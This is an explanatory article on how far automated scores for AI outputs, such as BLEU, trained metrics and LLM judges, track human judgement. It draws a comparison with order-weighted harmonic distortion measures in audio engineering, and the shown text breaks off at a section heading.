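# Calibrating automated evaluation metrics to human judgement: lessons from weighting amplifier harmonic distortion by order squared

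## Distortion figures and automated scores

Total harmonic distortion (THD) measures what an amplifier adds to a pure tone. Manufacturers quote it as a percentage, and a lower percentage should mean cleaner sound. Automated metrics do a comparable job in artificial intelligence (AI). An automated metric is any procedure that scores a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer without a person rating that output. Engineers use both kinds of number to estimate how good people will find the result, because asking people is slow and costly.

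The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for objective measurements of perceived audio quality* (2023) describes listening tests as "both time consuming and expensive". Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluations of machine translation could take months and required labour that could not be reused. A figure that a computer produces in seconds is clearly preferable, provided it ranks audio or translations in roughly the order people would.

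THD can fail that condition badly. Lee and Geddes (2003), in *Auditory Perception of Nonlinear Distortion*, asked 34 listeners to rate 21 distorted versions of one music clip, on a scale where higher numbers meant worse sound. A version with 51% THD received a mean rating of 0.37, close to the best in the set, while one with 0.1% THD received 3.28, the second worst. Lee and Geddes were proposing a rival measure and chose distortions that covered a very wide range, so the 51% case is probably more extreme than anything an amplifier buyer would encounter. But the ITU standard also concludes that nobody has really shown a reliable relationship between THD and perceived quality.

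### How one tone becomes many

An ideal amplifier is linear. Its output is the input multiplied by a constant, so a tone goes in and the same tone comes out louder. In a real amplifier the line relating input to output bends a little. Voishvillo (2006), in *Assessment of Nonlinearity in Transducers and Sound Systems*, describes the simplest case, where the output depends only on the input at the same instant and a sum of powers describes the bend:

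output = a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …

Let the input x be a pure tone, A·cos(ωt), where A is its amplitude and ω its frequency. Since cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½cos(2ωt), the squared term produces a new tone at twice the original frequency, with amplitude a₂A²/2. The cubed term produces one at three times the original frequency, with amplitude a₃A³/4, and slightly alters the original tone. Higher powers produce tones at higher multiples of the frequency. These new tones are the harmonics, and the original tone is the fundamental. A harmonic's order, n, is its frequency divided by the fundamental's, so for a tone of 1,000 hertz, the harmonic of order 2 is at 2,000 hertz and the harmonic of order 9 is at 9,000 hertz.

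To get the THD, an engineer measures the amplitude of each harmonic (H₂, H₃ and so on), squares these amplitudes, adds them, takes the square root and divides by the amplitude of the fundamental, H₁:

THD = √(H₂² + H₃² + H₄² + …) / H₁

Suppose the fundamental has an amplitude of 1 volt, the second harmonic 0.03 volts and the third 0.04 volts. The squares of the two harmonics are 0.0009 and 0.0016, their sum is 0.0025, and the root of that is 0.05, so the THD is 5%. (Some standards, including one that Voishvillo quotes, divide by the whole signal instead of the fundamental, but the difference is negligible at this level.) Moving the 0.04 volts from order 3 to order 9 leaves the THD at 5%, because the formula weights every order equally. Voishvillo objects that the same THD can come from low harmonics or from high ones, and that the high ones are associated with audible distortion.

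The figure is also measured with only one tone at one level. Doubling the input amplitude roughly doubles the fundamental but quadruples the second harmonic, so the second harmonic's share of the signal doubles too. Music contains many tones at once, and a nonlinear amplifier mixes them in ways that a single test tone cannot reveal.

None of this arithmetic involves a listener. In *The Effect of Nonlinear Distortion on the Perceived Quality of Music*, Tan and Moore (2003) regret that engineers use the word "distortion" for both the physical process and the impression it makes, which listeners may describe as harshness, roughness, crackles or clicks. THD measures a symptom of the physical process, so listeners are still needed to measure the impression.

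### What a listening test involves

For very small defects, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) prescribes a panel of expert listeners and finds that 20 are often enough. Each listener can switch freely among three versions of a short excerpt. The first is the undistorted reference, labelled as such. The other two are the same reference and the version under test, in an order that neither the listener nor the experimenter knows. The listener grades these two against the labelled reference, from 5.0 ("imperceptible") down to 1.0 ("very annoying"). The hidden reference is a control, because a listener who repeatedly marks it down is guessing.

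When the defects are plain to hear, listeners can rate several versions side by side, including some deliberately spoiled to fix the lower part of the scale. The ITU describes this method in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), and still considers listening tests the most reliable way to measure audio quality. In a paired comparison, listeners hear two versions and report which is better and by how much, on a seven-step scale from "much better" to "much worse" (ITU, 1990). The ITU warns in *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) that ratings and comparisons may give different results, so listeners' judgements depend somewhat on how the experimenter asks for them.

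Listening tests take a lot of work. In the study by Lee and Geddes, each listener rated every version at least three times, in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. In total, the study took more than 2,000 ratings and at least 34 hours of listening to cover 21 versions of a single 15-second excerpt. According to the ITU guidance for small impairments, the result is valid, in principle, only for the listeners who took part.

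### Three kinds of score for AI outputs

The first automated metrics for text measured overlap. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues offered as an "automated understudy" for human judges, compares a machine translation with one or more professional translations of the same passage. It counts how many of the machine's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the professional versions, and combines the counts into one score, which is lowered if the translation is too short. ROUGE, from 2004, applies a similar idea to summaries. The assumption behind BLEU is that a translation is better the closer it is to professional work. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, named the main difficulty at the outset, which is that many correct translations differ in their choice and order of words. If the reference is "The talks collapsed on Friday", the translation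 "The talks resumed on Friday" shares four of its five words with the reference but reverses the meaning. Measured by word overlap, it ranks above "The negotiations broke down on Friday", which is correct but shares only three of its six words.

For the next kind of metric, developers collect human scores for many outputs and train a model to predict them. Translation metrics of this kind, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, predict a translation's quality from the translation itself and a reference, the source text or both. Outside translation, Google's Perspective API, trained on ratings from crowd workers, estimates the probability that people will find a sentence toxic.

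The third kind, now in wide use, is the LLM judge, a large language model that is given grading instructions and returns a grade. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, attribute its rise to the cost of human evaluation and to the weak correlation of BLEU and ROUGE with human judgement on complex or creative tasks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, used a typical set-up with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The prompt contained a 0-to-2 grading rubric, three graded examples and the policy text that the chatbot had retrieved, and the judge returned a score for each criterion. Some judges also need a correct answer for comparison. The translation judge in *Hy-MT3* (2026) can work with or without one.

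| Kind of metric | What it takes in | What it gives out | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| THD | Amplitudes of the harmonics of a test tone | A percentage | Nowhere |
| Text overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | The output and one or more reference texts | A share of matching words and phrases | In writing the references |
| Trained metric (COMET, MetricX) | The output with a source text, a reference or both | A predicted rating | In the ratings used for training |
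| LLM judge | Instructions, a scale or rubric, the output, often examples or a correct answer | A grade, a verdict or a choice between two outputs | In the rubric, the examples and the model's own training |

The most systematic recent test, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), combined ten current models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. When these judges scored sentences for sentiment and toxicity, their average scores were only 0.11 points from the human average on a scale of 1 to 7, which is a good result. They were also 96.5% accurate at marking answers to hard questions right or wrong with the correct answer in view, but this figure is slightly inflated because the judges' own near-unanimous votes determined the correct mark for most items. According to an analysis the paper cites, fewer than 8% of text-generation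 studies that use an LLM judge validate it against human judgement. This omission matters because judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers.

### Correlation and rank agreement

Researchers usually report how well a metric follows a panel as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when metric scores are plotted against human ratings. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect falling line. Lee and Geddes found a correlation of −0.42 between THD and listeners' ratings of how bad the clips sounded, so versions with more measured distortion tended to bother listeners less, the opposite of what a distortion metric should show. But with only 21 versions, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6% of the time, so the safe conclusion is that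 THD was not a useful predictor in this set.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it measures agreement about order, which is often all that matters. The two can differ a good deal. Across 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.75 between experts' scores and BERTScore, a metric that compares texts by a language model's internal representation of their words. The Spearman correlation was 0.43. A few very poor translations can produce such a gap, because their extreme scores raise the Pearson correlation even when the metric orders the other translations poorly. Training a metric on human ratings doesn't guarantee that it will work well on unfamiliar material. BLEURT, whose developers had trained it this way, had the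 weakest Pearson correlation in the same study, 0.32.

Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of items that the metric and the panel put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a value of 0.1 means the metric ordered 55 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by chance. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) reports a value below 0.1 for BLEU against human rankings of systems translating a classic Chinese novel. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the trained metrics MetricX and COMET agreed with people best, although their fine-tuning had not included Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with people was close to random in one direction of translation and moderate in the other.

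A metric can order most pairs correctly and still make a serious error. Voishvillo reprints results from 1950 by the engineer D. Shorter, who measured the distortion of six sound systems and had listeners classify them. Listeners placed 13 of the 15 possible pairs in different classes, and the plain sum of harmonics ordered 11 of those 13 correctly. Both mistakes involved a system that listeners called "bad". Its distortion measured 2.3%, lower than that of a system they rated "just perceptible" (2.6%) and one they rated "perceptible" (3.3%), so anyone choosing among those three by the figure alone would have picked the worst.

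Rank correlations are unstable when only a few systems are compared. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1.0 to 0.5. For Fongbe, the bottom two systems had nearly tied average human scores of 1.05 and 1.03, and BLEU ranked them in the opposite order. The usual formula gives a correlation of 0.5 in this case, but the paper's table reports 1.0.

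A metric may rank whole systems sensibly, because errors average out over hundreds of outputs, and still be a poor guide to which of two outputs is better. Correlation also can't be used to tell whether scores are too high or too low throughout, since adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. And people disagree among themselves, which limits how closely a metric can be expected to agree with them. When GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), its choice matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs, so the 68% figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 80%.

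### The question for the comparison

Some audio engineers responded to THD's failures by weighting the harmonics they already measured, each in proportion to the square of its order. The people who build scores for AI outputs could do something similar by counting the errors and weighting each kind by how much people mind it. The published literature does not seem to draw this comparison. It is an argument to be tested, and it could be wrong.

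The question to settle is when fixed weights, chosen because they matched one panel's judgements, will still match people's judgements of outputs that nobody has rated yet. A harmonic's order is a property of the signal and doesn't depend on the listener, but the quality of a chatbot's answer may depend on who is judging and what the user needed it for. The answer may also come from a model that its developers trained to score well.

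## Weighting harmonics by the square of their order

By the 1930s engineers knew that high harmonics bother listeners more than low ones. In December 1937 the Radio Manufacturers Association (RMA), an American trade body, accounted for this in its specification for testing broadcast receivers. Testers were to multiply the amplitude of the nth harmonic by n/2 before adding the harmonics. This leaves the second harmonic unchanged, multiplies the third by 1.5 and doubles the fourth. *Weighted THD*, a short history of the idea, describes the factor as an attempt to reflect how objectionable the higher orders sound. Few manufacturers seem to have adopted the weighting.

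### Shorter's three tables

D. E. L. Shorter, a BBC engineer, tried the RMA's factor on real equipment and found it too mild. His paper, published in *Electronic Engineering* in April 1950, covers the six sound systems whose results Voishvillo reprints. A forum user, morricab, quotes its central passage at length in *Subjective sound quality and distortion metrics*.

Shorter ranked the systems three times, from most to least measured distortion. In the first table he weighted all harmonics equally. In the second he weighted the nth harmonic by n/2, which got the ranking partly right but made systems A and B look equally bad, "which is far from being the case". In the third he used n²/4, which matched the listeners' ranking and clearly separated A from B.

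Dividing by 4 again leaves the second harmonic unchanged. The third now counts 2.25 times, the fifth 6.25 times and the tenth 25 times. According to Audioholics' *Human Hearing* (2005), a survey of listening studies, Shorter combined the weighted amplitudes in the same way as for ordinary THD:

weighted THD = √[(H₂)² + (2.25·H₃)² + (4·H₄)² + … + (n²/4·Hₙ)²] / H₁

He also ignored harmonics weaker than 0.03%, according to *Measuring and Analyzing Intermodulation* (Le Bel, 1951). Weights this steep require some cut-off. The weight at order 20 is 100, so a stray 0.02% from the measuring instrument would add as much to the score as a 2% second harmonic.

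This is weaker evidence than the later reputation of n²/4 suggests. The unweighted figure already put all but two pairs of systems in the right order, so the weighting corrected only those two. Shorter chose it after n/2 proved inadequate on the same six systems, so it was fitted to these results rather than predicting them. Audioholics and *Euphonic Distortion*, an article in the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, both summarise the study, but neither reports how many listeners took part. Six systems are also too few to distinguish a square rule from a somewhat steeper one. Hegglun (2012), in *Towards a reconciliation of measurements with listening tests*, states that Shorter found n² too weak, although Shorter's text reports that it gave the right order.

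M. V. Callendar published a reply under the same title in the same journal in October 1950. Le Bel cites Callendar's finding that the ratio of intermodulation distortion to harmonic distortion in various valves did not agree well with the computed values. Intermodulation distortion consists of the new frequencies that appear when a nonlinear device carries several tones at once. Le Bel also reports that another engineer, Pappas, observed ratios from below 1 to over 6 in various amplifiers. Because the ratio varies, engineers cannot reliably work out the intermodulation from the harmonics of a single tone, and Le Bel concluded that the only sure way to know the intermodulation is to measure it. He also suspected that intermodulation tests agree better with the ear because they automatically give extra weight to high-order distortion, though he had no listening data to show it.

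### Two amplifiers that change places

Suppose amplifier P has 1.0% second harmonic and 0.3% third. Amplifier Q has no second harmonic, but has 0.3% third, 0.2% fifth, 0.15% seventh and 0.1% ninth.

| | Amplifier P | Amplifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| THD (all orders equal) | 1.04% | 0.40% |
| Weighted by n/2 | 1.10% | 0.96% |
| Weighted by n²/4 | 1.21% | 3.08% |

Amplifier Q has much lower THD than P. Weighting by the RMA's factor nearly closes the gap, and weighting by Shorter's makes Q's score worse than P's. Q's ninth harmonic, at 0.1%, is the smallest in the table, but Shorter's weight of 20.25 raises it to 2.03%, the largest contribution to Q's score. P's score changes little because most of its distortion is second harmonic, which has a weight of 1.

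The result depends heavily on the exponent. If the weight is n/2 raised to some power, P and Q tie at a power of about 1.13. Choosing the square over the plain ratio therefore determines which of the two amplifiers is rated better, and that choice needs evidence from listeners.

### Wigan's equally unpleasant sounds

Another BBC engineer, E. R. Wigan, provided more evidence. *Unpleasantness of Distorted Sounds* (Wigan, 1959), published in *Nature*, presents a first version of his criterion and compares his test sounds to staccato piano notes. The full paper, *New Distortion Criterion. Part 1* (Wigan, 1961), sets out to find the "rate of exchange" between the degree of distortion and the loss of quality. *Parametry toru radiofonicznego* (Rutkowski and Issakiewicz, 1962), a detailed Polish digest, describes the experiments.

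Six experienced listeners sat in two rows about two metres from a loudspeaker hidden behind a thin curtain, in an office damped to resemble a sparsely furnished sitting room. They heard pulses of pure tone, usually about 40 milliseconds long, at a moderate loudness. Wigan distorted the pulses with a diode, which clips the wave by cutting off the part of each cycle above a set level.

He asked listeners only which of two distorted sounds, A or B, was more unpleasant, because he thought it would be very hard to train people to grade distortion on a scale. They heard a clean pulse before and after each distorted one, and heard the whole sequence twice so that they could check their first opinion. Each listener voted with a five-position switch that ran from "A clearly worse" through "equal" to "B clearly worse". Listeners gave their opinions more readily once they knew that the votes were anonymous.

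Between rounds, Wigan changed the amount of distortion in B by dilution, which means restoring part of what the diode had cut off. At full strength the whole peak was missing, and at half strength only half of it. Dilution changes the size of the difference signal (the distorted waveform minus the undistorted one) but not its shape. Wigan plotted the votes against the strength of B to find the point at which A and B were equally unpleasant. In the digest's illustration, B at strength 3.6 is as unpleasant as A at strength 5, so at full strength B is worse by a ratio of 5 to 3.6.

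The main experiment used tones clipped for different fractions of the cycle and diluted until listeners found them equally unpleasant. The areas under the difference signals were unequal, so listeners could not have been judging the power in the harmonics. But the slopes of the difference signals were almost the same. Wigan repeated the experiment with other pitches, other clipping levels and several other groups of listeners, and got the same result. He concluded that people judge a distorted sound by how fast it departs from what they expect to hear.

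Some of his further tests supported this idea. When he mixed two tones into a lopsided wave and clipped one side or the other, the version with the steeper difference signal sounded worse. Raising the pitch by an octave also made the distortion more unpleasant, as it should if slope matters, but only within a narrow range of frequencies. A test of loudness failed because listeners compared each sound with an imagined clean sound of the same loudness, instead of comparing the loud and quiet sounds with each other as instructed.

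Engineers usually measure a spectrum and not a slope, so Wigan proposed a score based on the harmonics:

C = Σ n²(pₙ − t), counting only harmonics where pₙ is greater than t

Here pₙ is the amplitude of the nth harmonic, as a percentage of the undistorted tone, and t is the level at which a harmonic becomes just audible. Wigan's n² differs from Shorter's n²/4 only by a constant factor, but Shorter squares the weighted amplitudes before adding them and Wigan does not. Wigan also subtracts a threshold from every harmonic, whereas Shorter drops only the very weak ones.

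With t set to zero, the scores of four equally unpleasant sounds differed by no more than 3%. A harder test compared tones clipped on one side with tones clipped on both. Listeners found the two equally unpleasant, and the scores for the two differed by no more than 15%. Wigan had expected clipping on both sides to sound worse because the fault occurs twice as often.

The threshold is less secure. Wigan took a clipped 500-hertz tone, filtered it into two versions with different ranges of harmonics, and had listeners match them. He found that the two versions' scores were equal when the threshold, t, was 0.3%. Background noise alone would have put it at about 0.1%. He attributed the rest to the tone itself, which makes its own harmonics harder to hear. In *New Distortion Criterion. Part 2*, Wigan (1961) calls the evidence on where the threshold matters inconclusive.

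For amplifiers P and Q, the threshold matters as much as the weights. Without it, P scores 6.7 and Q scores 23.2. At t = 0.1%, the scores are 5.4 and 6.8, and at about 0.12% they tie. At Wigan's fitted value of 0.3%, none of Q's harmonics is strong enough to count, so Q scores zero and P scores 2.8. This is the same ranking as THD gives, even though the weights are still n². According to the digest, t is between 0.1% and 0.5% in practice, so 0.3% is not an extreme choice.

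Wigan's scores were also better for matching sounds than for grading them. As a rough guide, Rutkowski and Issakiewicz give scores of 10 to 20 for barely noticeable distortion and more than 100 to 200 for very unpleasant distortion. But they describe how the score relates to the degree of unpleasantness as an unsolved problem. They add that only tests under much more varied conditions, which nobody had yet done, could establish the criterion's value.

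### Why the square suits clipping

Weighting by n² works on clipped tones for a mathematical reason. The difference signal is zero while the diode is not clipping. It leaves zero when clipping begins and returns to zero when clipping ends, and its slope jumps at both points, forming corners.

Let θ be the position in the cycle. If the clipping is centred on the peak of the tone, the difference signal D is a sum of harmonics, plus a constant and some of the fundamental, which play no part in the score:

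D(θ) = Σ pₙ cos(nθ)

Differentiating once gives the slope and multiplies the nth term by n. Differentiating again gives the rate at which the slope changes, and multiplies by n a second time:

D″(θ) = −Σ n²pₙ cos(nθ)

The weighted value n²pₙ is the strength of the nth harmonic in the second derivative. At a corner the slope changes all at once, which makes the second derivative an infinitely narrow spike with an area equal to the jump in slope. A spike contains every harmonic at equal strength, so pₙ falls roughly as 1/n². Multiplying by n² undoes this fall and leaves a number proportional to the jump. Each cycle has two corners, and their spikes reinforce each other at some orders and partly cancel at others, so a steady reading requires several harmonics.

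The next table gives calculated values for ideal clipping that lasts a quarter of each cycle, without dilution. In the last column, the diode clips the bottom of the wave as well as the top.

| Order | Amplitude, one side clipped (%) | Amplitude × n², one side | Amplitude × n², both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.50 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.31 | 47.7 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 48.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 26.5 | 53.1 |
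| 6 | 0.21 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 37.1 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 45.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 28.6 | 57.3 |
| Sum | | 272 | 280 |

The amplitude falls by a factor of 21 from order 2 to order 9, but the weighted amplitude is almost the same at both orders. Clipping both sides cancels the even harmonics and doubles the odd ones, so the total hardly changes. This explains why Wigan's score was nearly the same for sounds that his listeners found equally unpleasant.

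The comparison of one-sided with two-sided clipping is weak evidence for n² in particular, because plain THD differs by only 12% between the two tones in the table, which is within the 15% that Wigan accepted. The comparison is more informative about how to add the harmonics. With n² weights and Shorter's method of squaring before adding, the tone clipped on both sides would score 40% higher than the tone clipped on one side, but the listeners heard no such difference.

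Tones clipped for different lengths of time are a better test of the weights. Suppose one tone is clipped for a sixth of the cycle and another for a third, and the second is diluted until its corners are as sharp as the first's. Based on Wigan's finding about slopes, listeners should find them about equally unpleasant. For harmonics up to the ninth, their THD is 4.3% and 9.0%, so the second is about twice the first. Their scores on Wigan's measure without a threshold are closer, at 169 and 197.

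The derivation also explains why a threshold is needed. If every harmonic contributes a similar amount, the sum grows with each one measured. For the one-sided tone in the table, measuring up to the 18th harmonic raises the total from 272 to 501. Wigan's own figures show the same dependence, since filtering out the upper harmonics lowered the score roughly in proportion to the bandwidth. Subtracting the threshold t stops the growth once the amplitudes fall below it. With t at 0.3%, no harmonic of the one-sided tone beyond the 12th counts.

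All of this applies to faults that put corners in the waveform. Clipping does this, and crossover distortion, a kink near the middle of the wave where one output transistor takes over from the other, nearly does too. If an amplifier's response bends gently, the harmonics fall faster than 1/n² and there is no particular reason to weight by n². A sudden jump in the signal produces harmonics that fall only as 1/n, so a weight of n would be enough to keep their contributions level. Shorter had already suggested thinking about distortion more in terms of "the complete series or the total waveform" than in terms of separate harmonics.

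### Masking

The usual explanation for why listeners mind corners is masking, which happens when a loud sound makes a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. According to *Distortion, Audibility, And Preferences* (Lelièvre and Olive, 2026), hearing divides sound into overlapping frequency bands, and strong energy in one band hides weaker energy in and around it. The fundamental often hides the second and third harmonics because they are close to it in frequency. The ninth is much further away, so it can be audible at a far lower level.

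In 1960, Bryan and Parbrook measured how strong the harmonics of a 360-hertz tone must be for listeners to hear them, and Audioholics tabulates some of their results. With the tone at 60 decibels, listeners could just hear a second harmonic of about 0.25% and a fourth of about 0.09%. At 70 decibels, the threshold rose to 0.45% for the second harmonic but fell to 0.045% for the fourth. A weight based on audibility would therefore count the fourth harmonic about 3 times as heavily as the second at the lower level and 10 times as heavily at the higher one, whereas Shorter's weighting counts it 4 times as heavily at both levels.

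Hegglun gives thresholds up to the 20th harmonic for low tones, based on data Fielder published in 1988. Dividing the threshold for the second harmonic by the threshold for a higher one gives a weight for the higher harmonic based on audibility alone.

| Order | n²/4 | 50 Hz tone at 80 dB | 50 Hz tone at 100 dB | 100 Hz tone at 110 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 28 | 40 | 6 |
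| 20 | 100 | 64 | 250 | 45 |

The weights rise with order in every column, as Shorter's do, and n²/4 is a fair compromise between the columns. But it is much too heavy for the 10th harmonic of the 100-hertz tone and too light for the 20th harmonic of the 50-hertz tone at 100 decibels. Hegglun prefers a cubic weight, n³/8, because the audibility curve at 100 decibels rises at a rate between a square and a cube. A cubic weight would be 125 at order 10 and 1,000 at order 20, more than any of the thresholds in Hegglun's table justifies.

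Masking explains only part of the rise. The 19th harmonic of a 50-hertz tone, at 950 hertz, is too far from the tone to be masked by it. There, the rise comes from the ear being much more sensitive around 1,000 hertz than at very low frequencies. With a higher-pitched tone, the upper harmonics would soon reach frequencies where hearing is less sensitive again, and eventually ones we can't hear. A weight that depends only on order can't account for this.

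Thresholds also measure only whether people can hear a harmonic, not how much it annoys someone who hears it clearly, which is what Shorter's and Wigan's listeners had to judge. Masking makes it plausible that high orders should count for more, but the case for the exact square still depends on a few listening tests and the geometry of clipping.

### Why THD is still the usual figure

The review site RTINGS has used Shorter's weights for headphones. *Harmonic Distortion Score And Tests* describes a test that plays a tone sweeping from 20 to 20,000 hertz, once at 94 decibels and again at 104. The software multiplied each harmonic by n²/4 and then applied A-weighting, a standard filter that reduces the frequencies to which the ear is less sensitive. It then averaged the results into a single number for each level. In a reply under an earlier page, *Weighted Harmonic Distortion Scores and Tests*,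 RTINGS said the highest harmonic it measured was the 10th. A-weighting partly compensates for the weakness of weighting by order alone, because it accounts for each harmonic's frequency. RTINGS changed its distortion test and scoring in March 2026, after a study of what listeners can hear.

Such uses are rare. Lelièvre and Olive still say that THD is almost always the first figure to come up in discussions of headphone distortion, and Hegglun finds that no weighting has become popular with amplifier designers or reviewers. One reason was the extra work. In 1951 an engineer who wanted to weight the harmonics had to measure each one with a wave analyser, which Le Bel called "tedious and time consuming", whereas THD needed only one reading. *Weighted THD* argues that unweighted THD became established in those years and remained the standard after spectrum analysis became easy.

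Hegglun offers another reason. Valve amplifiers produced little high-order distortion, so THD tracked their sound quality well enough and designers saw no need to replace it. Transistor amplifiers, which arrived in the 1960s, produced more high-order distortion. THD then stopped tracking sound quality, but engineers kept using it.

### Five assumptions

An order-weighted score predicts what listeners think only if five assumptions hold. The same is true of any score that counts faults and gives each kind a fixed weight, including one for translations or chatbot answers.

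1. The faults can be identified and measured. This is fairly easy with harmonics, because a spectrum analyser lists them. But the score is blind to anything the list leaves out, such as harmonics above the 10th in the RTINGS test.

2. Their weighted effects add. Shorter and Wigan added them in different ways, and for clipping on one side or both the choice changed the result more than the weights did. Keith Howard's listening for Stereophile raises a deeper problem. He found a full set of harmonics less annoying than its odd harmonics alone or its even harmonics alone. No score that adds up positive contributions can reproduce that order, whatever the weights, because the full set contains everything in the other two. Howard was a single listener who knew what he was comparing, so this is a warning more than a refutation.

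3. A fault counts the same in every context. The audibility figures already vary with loudness and pitch. Wigan also found that listeners' judgements shifted with the notes just before, with fatigue and with whether they knew the language being spoken.

4. The panel stands for the people who matter. Wigan's main panel was six experienced listeners. Hegglun estimates that the most sensitive people can hear distortion about 10 decibels weaker than the average listener can, which is about a third of the amplitude. Training matters too. In a 1981 study that Audioholics lists, James Moir found that people detected smaller amounts of distortion as they learned to recognise it.

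5. Makers do not design to the score. Shorter measured systems that nobody had built to do well on n²/4. A designer who knows the formula can look for the cheapest way to lower the number, for instance by moving distortion into harmonics just below the cut-off or just above the highest order that the tester measures. Hegglun complains that nearly every designer of transistor amplifiers now aims for the lowest possible THD, and that this discourages work on circuits with higher THD that often sound very good.

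## From test tones to music and speech

An order-weighted score is useful only if the faults that engineers measure are the ones people hear. Engineers usually measure the harmonics of a single tone, but an amplifier playing speech or music also produces intermodulation. Shorter's study already had this mismatch, according to Voishvillo, because he measured his six systems with one mid-range tone but played his listeners a piano recording.

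### Two tones, then thirty

Errede, in *Theory of Distortion II*, a set of university lecture notes, works through the algebra of intermodulation for pairs of tones such as 1,000 and 950 hertz, which are roughly a semitone apart. Call the tones cos a and cos b. If the device adds a little of the input's square, the output includes:

(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½cos 2a + ½cos 2b + cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

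The last two terms are the intermodulation, and each has twice the amplitude of a harmonic. A cubed term gives a longer list.

| Term in the curve | Harmonics | Intermodulation products | Amplitude of each product, relative to a harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1,900 and 2,000 Hz | 50 and 1,950 Hz | 2 times |
| Cubed | 2,850 and 3,000 Hz | 900, 1,050, 2,900 and 2,950 Hz | 3 times |

A second harmonic is an octave above its note, so it blends in. Intermodulation products at 900 and 1,050 hertz aren't harmonics of either note, and Keith Howard explains in Stereophile that such products are generally dissonant. Some also fall below the notes that cause them, where masking is weaker.

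Brockbank and Wass (1945), in *Non-Linear Distortion in Transmission Systems*, analysed the distortion of complex signals such as speech and music. Howard reports their finding that with 30 or more component tones, the harmonics carry less than 1% of the power of the intermodulation. The algebra above shows why. With n equally strong tones, a squared term produces n harmonics and n(n − 1) sum and difference tones, each with four times the power of a harmonic. The intermodulation therefore has 4(n − 1) times the power of the harmonics, which is 4 times for two tones and 116 times for thirty. With a cubed term and thirty tones, the ratio is about 20,000.

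Harmonics can still be informative. Brockbank and Wass gave designers limits on the harmonics of a single tone that would keep the distortion of a complex signal below a chosen power. Their method works only if one fixed curve, the same at every frequency, relates the device's output to its input. That curve produces both the harmonics and the intermodulation, and Voishvillo notes that high-order curves produce far more intermodulation products than low-order ones. Shorter's weights may have worked on piano music partly because high harmonics were a sign of intermodulation he hadn't measured. Brockbank and Wass's method fails for loudspeakers because their output also depends on the input a moment earlier.

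More power doesn't necessarily mean more audible distortion, either. Hegglun doubts that many faint products add up to something people can hear, because they add only if they fall within the same band of hearing. He also points out that music usually masks distortion better than a single low tone does. The first objection is weak for dense music, because a squared term acting on thirty tones produces 870 sum and difference tones, an average of about 36 for each of the 24 bands he describes. The second objection is more serious, and answering it requires listening tests.

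### Measuring the bend itself

Measuring intermodulation directly did not solve the problem when Lee and Geddes tried it for the same 21 versions of a music clip on which THD had failed. They used tones of 100 and 6,000 hertz, mixed in a ratio of 4 to 1. The correlation with listeners' ratings of how bad the clips sounded was −0.35, hardly different from the −0.42 for THD. Two tones at one level are still much simpler than music. Many of the products of this pair also fall within a few hundred hertz of the 6,000-hertz tone, and that tone can mask them.

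Lee and Geddes proposed to score the curve instead of any test signal. If T(x) is the output for an input x between −1 and 1, their GedLee metric is:

G = √ ∫ cos²(πx/2) · [T″(x)]² dx, taken from x = −1 to x = 1

The second derivative T″ measures how sharply the curve bends at each input level. The cosine factor is 1 at zero input and falls to 0 at full level, so bends that affect quiet sounds count most. Voishvillo's reasons for this are that music spends most of its time at low levels and that quiet sounds mask little. The metric resembles order-squared weighting, which emphasises corners in the distorted waveform, but it measures the bends in the curve that cause those corners.

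The GedLee metric had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, much better than the other two. Lee and Geddes then removed the three versions that scored above 10 on their metric, and the correlation rose to 0.95, the only figure for it in their abstract. Removing them makes the metric look better than it was, because these were the cases where it failed. They scored between 10.4 and 23.4 but received mean ratings of only 2.1 to 2.3, while a version that scored 9.4 received the worst rating of all, 4.18. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to such extremes, is about 0.84 when calculated from the published table for all 21 versions, so the metric ordered the set well but exaggerated the worst scores. These results are for one clip and come from the people who invented the metric, and an engineer can apply the metric only to a device whose curve is known.

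An informal test by Voishvillo at the loudspeaker maker JBL supports the emphasis on quiet sounds. He applied two kinds of distortion to a test tone and a pop recording. One clipped everything above half the maximum level, which gave a THD of 22.6% on the tone. The other silenced everything below 5% of the maximum, which gave 2.9%. The two sounded only moderately different on the tone, but on the music the clipping was tolerable and the 2.9% distortion was not. The THD figures were correct for the tone, but a full-level tone spends only about 3% of its time in the silenced zone, whereas quiet passages of music may spend most of their time there.

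### Thirty-two distortions of speech and jazz

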